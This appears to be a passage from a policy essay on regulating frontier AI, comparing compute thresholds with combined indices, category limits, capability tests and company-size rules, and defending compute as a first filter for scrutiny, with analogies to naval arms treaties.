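AI laws should be easier to revise than naval treaties were, because the European Commission does not need the consent of the companies it regulates. Deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold is harder. *The Closing Window* argues that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it, but warns that this would stop working if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, proposes raising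 the threshold whenever models at the current level prove safe, so that only the largest developers have to comply. A single threshold cannot do both, but a regulator could use two, with a rising one to identify the frontier and a falling one for a specific danger such as help with biological weapons.

A second criterion is most useful when it covers what the main one leaves unrestricted. Transformer suggests also testing models below the compute threshold if their capabilities are similar to those of models above it, and admits that this is a bit of a fudge. The EU can already do something similar by designating models below $10^{25}$ FLOP. The weakness is that somebody has to notice such a model first.

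A combined index would have fewer political problems than the yardstick, since a regulator could set the weights without bargaining with a rival. Ansari describes Watson's proposal for a weighted framework that includes sources of capability other than compute. But developers would look for whatever the weights undervalued, and each new training method could make the weights wrong again.

Limits by category suit dangers that come from a recognisable kind of model. The revoked American executive order, for example, set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Such a rule is less useful for a general-purpose model that learns the same biology from ordinary text.

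Direct tests come closest to measuring what governments care about, and Scher and colleagues would prefer limits on capability if anyone could reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Nobody can, so a test comes too late to prevent the training of a dangerous model, though it can still delay its release. Lamberth and Scharre add that after inspectors leave, a state can change military software far more quickly than it can build another missile. A test result is therefore reliable only for the version the inspectors tested.

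Rules based on a company's size are easy to check but can easily miss models that they should cover. For example, California's revenue test exempts some developers from the heaviest duties and doesn't bring any additional models under the rules. A broader law could cover every advanced model from a company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. That would include a model like GPT-5, whatever the size of its final training run.

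Transformer argues against thresholds based on the money spent on a model or its number of users, because these track performance even less well than compute does and many such figures are available only after release. A threshold based on a company's total research budget would avoid the timing problem but would still miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model.

### Compute as a first filter

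Defenders of compute thresholds usually present them as a way to select models for closer examination, not as a measure of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim, 2024) calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and Heim and Koessler take the same view. *Transformer* adds that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would cost more than many startups could afford, and that those abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the developer loses only some time and money.

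A compute threshold fails when a dangerous model falls below it, because the law then doesn't require anyone to test that model. This could happen even at the frontier, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 shows, but it is more likely with the cheaper models that follow. Transformer acknowledges that its defence covers only the first appearance of a dangerous ability, and not what to do when smaller models gain the same ability. The MTCR's strictest controls have a similar weakness, since they don't cover light attack drones.

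Regulators cannot know how many dangerous models a compute threshold misses unless they test some models below it. If they tested 50 at random and found no dangerous abilities, up to 6 percent of the models below the threshold could still be dangerous, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Random testing is a slow way to find something rare, so regulators would do better to start with models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest. *Mogami*'s announced guns and speed offered a similar clue before the war that she exceeded her declared tonnage, but the US Navy responded by matching her guns.
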